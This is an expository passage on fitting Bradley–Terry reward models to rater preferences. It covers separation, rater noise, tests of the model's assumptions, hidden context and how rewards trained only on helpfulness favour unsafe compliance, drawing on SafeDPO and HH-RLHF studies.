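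Better training of raters can thus change the unit of the reward during a project. If the BeaverTails raters' helpfulness choices became less noisy as their agreement with the researchers rose, late labels would imply larger reward gaps than early labels for the same answers. This assumes that raters are equally noisy. Mixing careful and careless raters shrinks the gaps and also distorts the curve that relates them to the raters' choices.

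### When one kind of answer always loses

The log-odds rise slowly at first as one answer wins more often, and then without limit.

| Share of comparisons won | Losses in 1,000 comparisons | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

If A beats the refusal C in every comparison, a larger reward gap between them always fits better, so no finite gap is best. Statisticians call this separation. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a table of comparison results avoids it exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

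Preference data routinely fail this condition. When a single rater ranks all the answers to a prompt, the top answer has no losses, so fitting that prompt's labels alone drives the reward gaps between answers to infinity. Sharing one network across prompts usually helps, because a type of answer that wins on one prompt loses on another. It helps much less with bare refusals of harmful requests, because they may lose to compliant answers on nearly every prompt under the BeaverTails rule that only completing the task counts.

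The estimated reward gap becomes sensitive to small errors well before the win rate reaches 100%. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for the gap that has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is roughly the probability that one answer wins. An error of half a percentage point in p shifts the gap by about 0.02 when p is 50%, but by about 0.5 when p is 99%. They conclude that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

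The labels put no upper limit on the gap, so the developer's training settings, including the length of training, determine its size. In the table-of-scores version, with a step size of 1 and A winning every time, the gap between A and C is 3.0 after 10 updates, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in updates adds about 2.3 units. Lambert reports that developers most often make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting, while Dai and colleagues made two.

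Another setting is regularisation, a penalty on large values. Fang and colleagues describe it, along with prior assumptions about the scores, as a standard way to guarantee a finite answer. Dai and colleagues penalised the average squared reward, with a multiplier of 0 in their first round and 0.01 in the next two. For a single pair that A always wins, the gap would be about 2.1 with a multiplier of 0.1, 3.9 with 0.01 and 5.8 with 0.001. A real network would produce different values, but its gaps would depend on the same choices. Developers normally choose these settings for accuracy on new pairs, which is the same whether A scores 4 or 8 units above C.

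### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to find the best answer only has to put the answers in the right order. The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter for this purpose, because any increasing function of the true reward ranks the same answer first. A developer who uses best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, can therefore ignore the prompt's constant, the raters' noise and even an arbitrary gap caused by separation.

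From this argument they derive an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. They train an ordinary classifier to predict, from an answer alone, whether it won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's score as the reward. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs and report that the classifiers work well.

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument, because the algorithm weighs each gain in reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a gap of 4 justifies a larger move than a gap of 2. Real reward models also put some pairs in the wrong order, and some of these mistakes matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy counts them all equally and often correlates poorly with the quality of the trained model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, warns that Bradley–Terry scores are noisy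 and have no upper bound, so a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

With a fixed safety penalty, the size of the reward gap between answers determines which one is selected, even in best-of-n sampling when the reward orders the answers perfectly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for instance, selects the answer with the highest reward after subtracting a fixed multiple of any harm score above a threshold. The running example needs only the yes-or-no safety label. We can subtract 3 from the reward of any unsafe answer and compare the original raters with raters who are half as noisy, whose choices double every reward gap.

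| Raters | A, after the penalty | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 | −1 | B |
| Half as noisy | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 | −2 | A |

Both groups of raters rank the answers A, B, C for helpfulness, and the penalty is the same, but the system gives lawful advice in the first case and explains how to get onto the neighbour's network in the second.

The penalty acts as a threshold on rater agreement. After a 3-unit penalty, A still beats B only if r(A) − r(B) is greater than 3, which means that more than 95% of raters would choose A. Less noisy raters reach that level of agreement more often, so improving the labels can weaken the penalty's effect even if its size stays the same.

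Separation is harder to correct for because the choices do not determine the size of the reward gap. Suppose only A and the refusal C are available, A has won every comparison between them, and the developer sets the penalty at 5. With a regularisation multiplier of 0.01, the gap is about 3.9 and the system refuses. With the same labels and a multiplier of 0.001, the gap is about 5.8 and the system gives the instructions.

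## Testing whether the labels obey the model

Fitting produces rewards whether or not the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what these rewards mean when the model is wrong. The fitted rewards are those whose predicted probabilities come closest on average to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. Two developers with the same raters and the same answers can therefore get different rewards if they compare different pairs.

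### Seven assumptions

The fitted numbers are helpfulness rewards only if the choices meet seven conditions.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail here | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per answer | Log-odds are differences between fixed scores | Raters weigh detail in one pair and tone in another | Check that log-odds add up across three answers |
| Other options don't matter | The odds of A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer | A ranking task includes two nearly identical refusals | Show the pair alone to some raters and in a longer list to others |
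| Transitivity | If most raters prefer A to B and B to C, most prefer A to C | Majorities run in a circle | Count circles and compare with the number expected by chance |
| Equal noise | Raters are equally error-prone on every pair | A refusal is easy to recognise, but a faulty instruction is not | Give some raters more time or expert help |
| One shared reward | Raters differ only by random error | Some raters ignore safety and others don't | Fit groups of raters separately |
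| No ties | Raters always have a preference | Raters flip a coin between two useless answers | Offer some raters an "equally helpful" option |
| Safety plays no part | Raters judge helpfulness alone | Every rater marks unsafe answers down | Vary the instructions or hide the safety labels |

The second assumption is Luce's choice axiom. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows why it fails for text, using the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose a person is equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat". Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at 50%, because "feline" would only take choices away from "cat". The axiom instead gives each message a probability of one third. Answers sampled from one language model are often rewordings of each other, so the same problem can arise when raters choose from a list.

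Ties matter because each five-part record must include a winner. Suppose 40% of raters see no difference between B, the lawful alternatives, and C, the bare refusal, and flip a coin. The rest choose B 88% of the time. B then wins 73% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap between B and C falls from 2 to about 1. Raters use a tie option when they have one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models, and 31% were ties.

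### The additivity check

The main test uses three answers to the same prompt. If each has one reward, the first two pairs fix the third, as in the running example:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Xing proves more generally that, for any connected set of comparisons, an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

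The test works only if the comparisons form closed loops. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests cannot detect a failure when the comparisons form a tree, with only one route between any two items. When each answer appears in only one comparison, as is common in ordinary preference data, some set of rewards can always match the choices. A developer who wants to test additivity therefore usually has to collect extra data, with many raters judging each of the three pairs.

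A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Suppose raters prefer A to B 88.1% of the time, and B to C equally often. The logistic curve implies that they prefer A to C 98.2% of the time, but if their errors follow a normal distribution, the figure is 99.1%. In the normal case, each answer still has a single score, but the log-odds for A over C don't equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs.

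Labels can also pass the test without reflecting any rater's judgment. Pukdee and colleagues show that labels exactly fit the Bradley–Terry model if winners and losers are drawn independently from two sources. For example, a developer might take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write it.

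Xing ran an additivity test on the Chatbot Arena votes, treating each language model as an item. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 model pairs. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the vote-weighted sum of squared log-odds unexplained. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true, sampling noise alone left 2.5% unexplained on average, and the chance of a share as large as the observed one was 0.8%. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, that chance rose to 6%.

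The misfit was small. The best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that loss was noise. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, so they show that one score per language model is not quite enough but provide little evidence about scores for individual answers.

### When half the raters leak

A larger failure occurs if raters treat safety differently. Suppose half the raters ignore safety as instructed, while the other half subtract 6 from any unsafe answer. The first group scores A, the working instructions, at 3, and the second scores it at 3 − 6 = −3. Both groups score B at 1 and C at −1.

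| Pair | Ignore safety | Subtract 6 | All raters | Log-odds for all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 1.8% | 44.9% | −0.20 |
| B over C | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| A over C | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 |

Each group obeys the Bradley–Terry model on its own, but the combined data do not. The log-odds for A over C are 2 + 2 = 4 among the raters who ignore safety and −4 + 2 = −2 among the others. For the combined data, additivity predicts −0.20 + 2.00 = 1.80, but the actual log-odds are 0.20.

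With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit is about 0.63 for B, 0 for A and −0.63 for C. These rewards predict that B beats C 78% of the time, compared with 88% in the data. The gap between the two safe answers falls from 2 to 1.26, although every rater agrees about them. This happens because the comparisons with A place it close to both B and C, and the fit can only match that by moving B and C closer together. Training a language model on these rewards therefore favors a constructive answer over a flat refusal less strongly.

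The size of the error depends on which pairs the developer collects, as Pukdee and colleagues' result implies. The gap between B and C is about 1.85 if raters compare that pair ten times as often as each of the other pairs, and about 0.60 if they compare it a tenth as often.

About 55 choices per pair give an 80% chance of detecting this leak at the 5% significance level. With 100 choices per pair, the discrepancy of 1.59 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.4. A subtler failure, in which raters share one reward but answer at random 10% of the time, requires nearly 500 choices per pair for the same 80% chance of detection.

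The safety labels can help locate the problem. Any penalty a rater gives unsafe answers cancels out when the three answers are all safe or all unsafe. If the log-odds add up for those sets but not for sets that mix safe and unsafe answers, raters probably differ in how they treat safety. Singh and Davidov's work supports narrowing the search this way. They show that for comparisons that record a numerical margin, if each pair is compared only once, a test is possible only if the analyst knows which items to suspect.

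### A leak that passes the test

Now suppose every rater subtracts 3 from unsafe answers. The average penalty is unchanged, but A's score is 0 for every rater.

| Pair | Mixed raters | Log-odds | Uniform leak | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 44.9% | −0.20 | 26.9% | −1.00 |
| B over C | 88.1% | 2.00 | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| A over C | 55.1% | 0.20 | 73.1% | 1.00 |

The log-odds for the uniform leak add up exactly, since −1 + 2 = 1. They follow the extended formula with k = 3, so the fit predicts every choice correctly even though A's reward is 3 units below its helpfulness. The gap between the two safe answers stays at 2.

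The labels must pass this test because the penalty for an answer is the same in every comparison. A Bradley–Terry reward can fit any bias that adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, such as a taste for short answers or a familiar format. More data or a better network would reproduce the bias more accurately. Developers need checks such as the altered instructions described earlier to find a uniform leak.

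This makes the test an unreliable measure of progress. If every rater subtracts 6, the log-odds add up and the labels pass the test. If the developer then retrains half the raters to ignore safety, the raters become the mixed group above, and their labels fail the test even though they now follow the instructions more closely.

### Why transitivity is too weak a test

Developers more often check whether preferences form cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if majorities prefer B to A and A to C, a majority also prefers B to C. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that the majority for B over C must be at least as large as each of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions, but so do many other models.

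The mixed raters satisfy both. B beats A 55.1% of the time, A beats C 55.1% of the time, and B beats C 88.1% of the time, so a developer who checked only for circular preferences would find nothing wrong.

Counting circles also has little statistical power. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built two overlapping circular triples into the preferences. The classical test, which counts circles, detected the problem 7.8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of about 5%. Their own test, which measures how far each pair departs from the fitted scores, detected it 81.8% of the time. But their test used numerical margins, which carry more information than just which item won, so a developer with ordinary preference labels should expect lower power.

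If three answers are equally good and a rater makes each comparison independently, the choices form a circle 25% of the time by chance. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when language models judged long answers to questions, circles appeared in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates could be compatible with the Bradley–Terry model if many of the answers were close in quality.

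*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models' choices between films, gives a better procedure. It compares the number of circles with the number in data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, then checks how well the fitted scores predict choices in pairs left out of the fit. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) gives a formal test of the weaker condition.

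Developers who use language models as raters have particular reason to run these checks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity across several language models and datasets. In every combination of model and dataset, violations exceeded what sampling noise could explain, even after additional controls. This pattern could not occur if each response had a single score and every choice had the same kind of random error.

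### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In the mixed group, the hidden context is whether the rater subtracts 6. Hidden context could also be the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions.

With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward provably ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that in effect ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. For the mixed raters, B wins 71.6% of its comparisons on average, A 50.0% and C 28.4%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count back to Zermelo.

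A Borda count depends on which other options are available. Suppose the comparisons also include four clumsier sets of instructions, each unsafe and with a helpfulness reward of 1. A beats each one 88% of the time in both groups. B beats each one 75% of the time, because raters who ignore safety split evenly and the others almost always choose B. A's average share of wins is now 75.4% and B's is 73.8%, so the fitted reward ranks A first, even though no rater's preferences have changed and B still beats A 55% of the time. Collecting more unsafe answers can therefore make the fitted reward rank the best unsafe answer above a safe one.

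Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward ranks answers in the same order as the raters' average score if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. When safety influences helpfulness labels, this condition fails because the influence affects only unsafe answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone.

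Their main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set of labels and on the two sets combined, without indicating which question the rater had answered. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each reward model scored one safe answer and one harmful answer.

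| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its low end | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Mixing the labels lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by 4.4 points, and the model still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. A developer who collects helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately can avoid this mixture, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may pursue different objectives without any record of it.

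The last two rows of the table show their remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. Ranking answers by the average of that range did no better on jailbreaks than an ordinary reward. The improvement came from ranking them by the first percentile, which penalises answers that some raters would score very low.

The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. In one version this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. In another version the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined labels had the lowest share in both versions, but 0.53 was the result for the combined labels in one and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other, so a developer would need a comparison dataset to interpret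 the number.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers need preferences over three answers when raters differ in ways the data don't record. For example, suppose each of the mixed raters ranks A, B and C by picking a favourite and then choosing between the other two, following Luce's rule. About 39% of the rankings would be A, B, C and 38% would be B, C, A. Only 11% would be B, A, C, the order implied by the fitted rewards. Complete rankings, which projects using the BeaverTails procedure already collect, would reveal the two camps.

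*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda result to groups with different hidden contexts and shows that the learned reward still keeps the order of a pair when the groups agree on it. In the example, all the raters prefer B to C, and the fitted reward scores B above C, though by too small a margin.

### Attention and defaults

Raters can also share the same values and still break the model, because some differences are harder to see than others. An error in a long set of technical instructions may take an hour to find, while anyone can recognise a refusal. Xing represents this by writing the log-odds of choosing A over B as

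log-odds = η + α(R(A) − R(B)).

Here R is the reward a rater would assign after careful thought. The attention multiplier α, which is never negative, measures how much of the difference in R the rater notices. The default η covers anything that favours one answer regardless of R, such as its position on the screen. Both α and η can vary from pair to pair.

If α is the same everywhere and η is zero, the Bradley–Terry model holds and only the unit of reward changes. If α varies, the fitted reward can put answers in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Xing's example has three answers with careful rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version, the best answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, because its advantages are hard to see, while the middle answer beats the worst 88% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards are about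 0.98 for the best answer, 1.11 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. The middle answer has the highest Borda count, at 64% compared with 60% for the best answer.

Choices alone cannot separate R, α and η. For example, if raters choose A over B half the time, the log-odds are zero, and at least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | R(A) − R(B) | α | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally helpful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
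| A is more helpful, but raters can't tell | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A is more helpful, and a safety leak cancels its lead | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Collecting a million more choices would confirm the 50% but would not rule out any of the three explanations. Xing proves the general result that, for any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices. A larger network has the same problem, since it learns from the same probabilities. Some defaults are easy to remove by design. For example, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a term for the order in which answers appear. A developer can cancel that effect by randomising the order, but no similar randomisation removes a reaction to the content of an unsafe answer.

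When raters pay less attention, it also takes more labels to tell which answer is better. The number needed grows with 1/α², so halving attention requires about four times as many labels. Xing recommends treating near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs with suspicion, because raters may have missed a difference between the answers.

Recording how long raters take could help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Comparing long answers is a very different task, since raters spend much of the time reading.

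### Models that assume less

Developers can replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that makes weaker assumptions. Each alternative needs extra data or computation, and none of them removes the effect of safety concerns on helpfulness labels when all raters share those concerns.

The simplest change is to let raters declare ties and to treat a tie as a third outcome in the model. In one common version, the strength of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths, so ties are most frequent between equally strong answers. When raters do choose, the odds are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The developer has to estimate one more parameter and collect new labels, because existing records don't show which choices were arbitrary. Raters may also declare ties to avoid difficult comparisons.

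**Response times.** Echenique, Fallah and colleagues recover the raters' average reward by combining choices with response times (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026). They assume that a rater gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. The method works even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice, but it assumes that all raters have the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

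For the mixed raters, the average rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. Recovering these averages would restore the correct gap of 2 between the safe answers, B and C. It would still understate A's helpfulness, which is 3, because half the raters penalized A despite instructions not to.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) represents an answer's reward as a probability distribution over the points on a rating scale. The distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent an answer that divides raters. The paper reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models on standard tests, though these tests don't measure whether the spread matches real disagreement.

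Both this method and that of Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the scores of the two answers as independent, which misrepresents a safety leak. Suppose raters make no random errors, half score A at 3 and a clumsier unsafe answer at 1, and the other half score them at −3 and −5. Every rater prefers A, but independent draws from these scores would put the clumsier answer ahead a quarter of the time, when they pair the second group's score for A with the first group's score for the clumsier answer. Ranking by the low end of the distribution marks A down because some raters object to it. If developers score safety separately, the safety penalty would then count the same objection again.

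**Separate rewards for groups.** *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. It looks for models that cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another. This approach would keep the mixed raters' two views of A separate, but someone would still have to decide which group had understood the instructions.

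A general preference model doesn't give each answer a single score. It takes two answers and predicts directly which one raters will choose, so it can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that these arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. It describes Nash learning from human feedback, which turns training into a game between two players, as a way to handle them. A related method, the maximal lottery, selects an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative beats more than half the time.

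These methods are less sensitive to which answers are in the pool. In a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), ordinary reward-based training chose the majority's favourite from two options, then switched almost entirely to the other when a third was added. The maximal lottery chose the majority's favourite both times. In the earlier example with four clumsier sets of instructions, the maximal lottery would choose B, which beats every other answer head to head.

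This method takes more computation, since finding the best of ten answers can require 45 pairwise predictions, while a reward model needs ten scores. It also produces no reward r, so a developer who planned to subtract a safety penalty C from r would have to build safety into the training in some other way. And the maximal lottery still chooses B only because some raters didn't follow the instruction to ignore safety. If they all had, A would have beaten B 88% of the time, and the lottery would have chosen A.

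## What a helpfulness-only reward says about unsafe answers

Suppose every rater ignores safety as instructed, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the developer has unlimited labels. In the wireless example, the fit then returns rewards of 3 for A (the working instructions), 1 for B (the lawful alternatives) and −1 for C (the bare refusal), up to an additive constant. The reward ranks A, the unsafe answer, first. This ranking is correct because A does what the user asked and the reward measures only helpfulness.

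### The ideal model trained on helpfulness alone

Training balances reward against distance from the reference model. As Kim and colleagues set out, the ideal trained model gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. If the reference model is equally likely to write A, B and C, and β is 1, the weights are e³, e¹ and e⁻¹, or about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4. The trained model therefore writes A 86.7% of the time, B 11.7% and C 1.6%.

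Between A and B alone, this model chooses A 88% of the time, exactly as often as the raters did. Nguyen and colleagues express the general relation as a ratio. Without a safety penalty, it becomes

trained odds of A over B = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

A small β therefore exaggerates the raters' preference. The table compares a reference model that writes A, B and C equally often with a more careful one that writes A 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C.

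| Reference model | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Even | 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Even | 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| Careful | 2 | 3.9% | 70.3% | 25.9% |
| Careful | 1 | 11.6% | 77.8% | 10.5% |
| Careful | 0.5 | 52.0% | 47.1% | 0.9% |

A careful reference model gives some protection against unsafe answers, but training on helpfulness weakens that protection. At a β of 0.5, the share of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 52%. Kim and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their DPO experiments, where the formula raises the raters' 7.4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, or about 485 million to 1. Real training stops well short of the formula's result but moves in the same direction.

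### Why more labels don't help

More labels would only make the estimate of A's lead more precise. With 100 comparisons of A and B, the 95% confidence interval for the raters' odds of preferring A is about 4:1 to 13:1. With 10,000 comparisons, it narrows to between 7.0:1 and 7.9:1. The unsafe answer stays ahead because the reward correctly estimates helpfulness but leaves out safety, which the developer also wants.

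Estimation error is a different problem. A reward model might overrate an answer because its training data included few similar ones, or because it uses length as a sign of quality. New labels on such answers can correct the reward.

A developer can check whether unsafe answers come from a target that leaves out safety or from a wrong estimate of helpfulness by having raters judge the same answers from the trained model for both qualities. If high-reward answers are helpful but unsafe, the reward estimates helpfulness accurately, but its target is incomplete. If raters find those answers unhelpful, the estimate is wrong. Both problems can occur in the same model.

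### What happens in training

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of using the public labels. They trained a version of Alpaca-7B on example answers from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training records and 3,000 test records. They then trained copies of this starting model with DPO, each on a different version of the preference data, and generated one answer from each copy to every test prompt. They used a public cost model from Peking University to classify the answers as harmless or harmful, and a public reward model to score their helpfulness. The helpfulness scale again sets the starting model at 0 and the model trained on helpfulness labels at 10.

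| Training data | Harmless answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 10 |
| Helpfulness labels, without pairs whose winner was unsafe | 50.5% | 9.04 |
| Harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 1.04 |
| SafeDPO, which swaps winner and loser when only the winner is unsafe | 97.2% | 4.86 |

Training on helpfulness labels appears to have made the starting model less safe. In a separate evaluation with another version of the cost model, 45.25% of the starting model's answers were harmless, compared with 36% of the trained model's. GPT-4 also judged the trained model less harmless than the starting model more often than the reverse, under two of the three sets of instructions that Kim and colleagues tried. The drop in harmless answers is much smaller than the ideal calculation would suggest. One likely reason is that the public helpfulness labels already favour some safe answers.

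The test prompts had safe answers available. Kim and colleagues classified answers to 798 prompts and found 473 where SafeDPO's answer was safe and the answer from the model trained on helpfulness was unsafe, and none where the reverse was true.

Deleting the pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe removes the records that directly reward unsafe answers, but about half of the answers from a model trained on the remaining pairs were still harmful. Kim and colleagues conclude that training has to actively penalise unsafe answers.

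Suppose there are 1,000 prompts like the wireless question, each with one comparison of A and B. Raters choose A in about 880 of these, and the filter deletes those records. The other 120 records, in which B wins, still push the model away from A. But for the 880 prompts, no record counters any tendency the starting model had to write A, so the model can only apply what it learned from other prompts. Swapping the winner and loser in the 880 records, instead of deleting them, would give 1,000 records that favour B.

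Training on comparisons between two safe answers may also make the model less safe. If raters prefer direct, detailed answers when the question is ordinary, the model can learn to answer dangerous requests more directly and in more detail too.

In a simple table of scores, 120 straight losses to B would push A's reward down without limit (a case of separation). Filtering has a weaker effect in practice because the comparisons that remain cover few prompts and training is short. The filtered dataset is also smaller, which may explain part of the difference from SafeDPO.

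The training data explain only part of SafeDPO's advantage, because its loss also includes a margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. When Kim and colleagues added the same margin to training on harmlessness labels, the share of harmless answers rose from 76.8% to 93.9%. When they used the margin with the filtered helpfulness labels, the share was only 62.1%, so the margin did not make up for the missing comparisons.

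SafeDPO scored about half as high for helpfulness as the model trained on helpfulness alone. Some loss is unavoidable when the most helpful answer is unsafe. In the running example, with an even reference model and a β of 1, the average helpfulness reward is 2.70. If the model could write only B and C, in the same proportions as before, the average would fall to 0.76, but the model would still choose the constructive answer over the refusal 88% of the time.

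### Testing the reward itself

Researchers can also check how a helpfulness reward ranks safe and unsafe answers before training an assistant on it. In an early example, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or harmlessness did "much worse than chance" on the other quality. Assistants trained only to be helpful were also far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained assistants on helpfulness labels alone as a starting point for a new method of making them harmless.

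Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined the conflict in more detail in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained six small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Three runs of each combination gave 54 reward models, all fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows their average accuracy on five tests of answer pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

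| Test | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that deserve a refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest requests that deserve a refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary instructions | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Hand-written adversarial instructions | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

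On dangerous requests, the models trained on helpfulness scored the refusal below the other answer almost every time. Their accuracy of 0.2% is too far below the 50% expected by chance to be explained by a failure to learn. In the running example, the true helpfulness rewards predict a similar result, with A beating the refusal C 98% of the time.

The size of the effect depends on the test. The helpfulness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the same dataset scored the harmful answer higher in only about half of their jailbreak pairs. The safe answers in those pairs may have been more useful than a bare refusal, and they used a different reward model.

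The HH-RLHF helpfulness data probably contain few dangerous requests, which is another reason to be careful about treating these results as raters' opinions. According to *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful answers only when collecting the harmlessness data. On the test of dangerous requests, the reward models were therefore largely extending a preference for compliance learned from ordinary conversations. The helpfulness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF provide much more direct evidence, because raters compared answers to harmful prompts.

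XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests that an assistant should refuse. The models trained on helpfulness scored the answer above the refusal for 91% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. For the models trained on harmlessness, the figures were 6% and 1%. Neither kind of model distinguished much between the two sets of requests.

The models trained on both kinds of label did better, favouring an answer for 64% of the harmless requests and 14% of the harmful ones. A developer who keeps the helpfulness and safety scores separate therefore needs a safety score that can identify harmless requests, not just one trained to prefer refusals.

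The last test in the table, on adversarial instructions, pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't. The models trained on helpfulness preferred the first only 21% of the time, compared with 65% for those trained on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers.

The models trained on harmlessness may instead have a general bias against answers that look helpful. On ordinary instructions, where the better answer usually also looks better, they chose correctly only 16% of the time. Such a bias would produce both this result and the earlier one. This test has only 46 pairs, but it does show that the helpfulness models made errors in judging helpfulness, since an answer that ignores the instruction is not helpful.

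Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one specialised model answered correctly and measured what share a model trained on both kinds of label also answered correctly. This share averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. It was 96% for ordinary instructions but only 24% for hand-written adversarial ones.

These averages are hard to interpret because, when two specialised models make opposite choices, one or the other is right on nearly every item. A model that consistently matches one of them therefore loses the items that only the other got right. On the adversarial instructions, the mixed models were about as accurate as the helpfulness models and kept little of the harmlessness models' advantage, though that advantage may not have reflected real skill.

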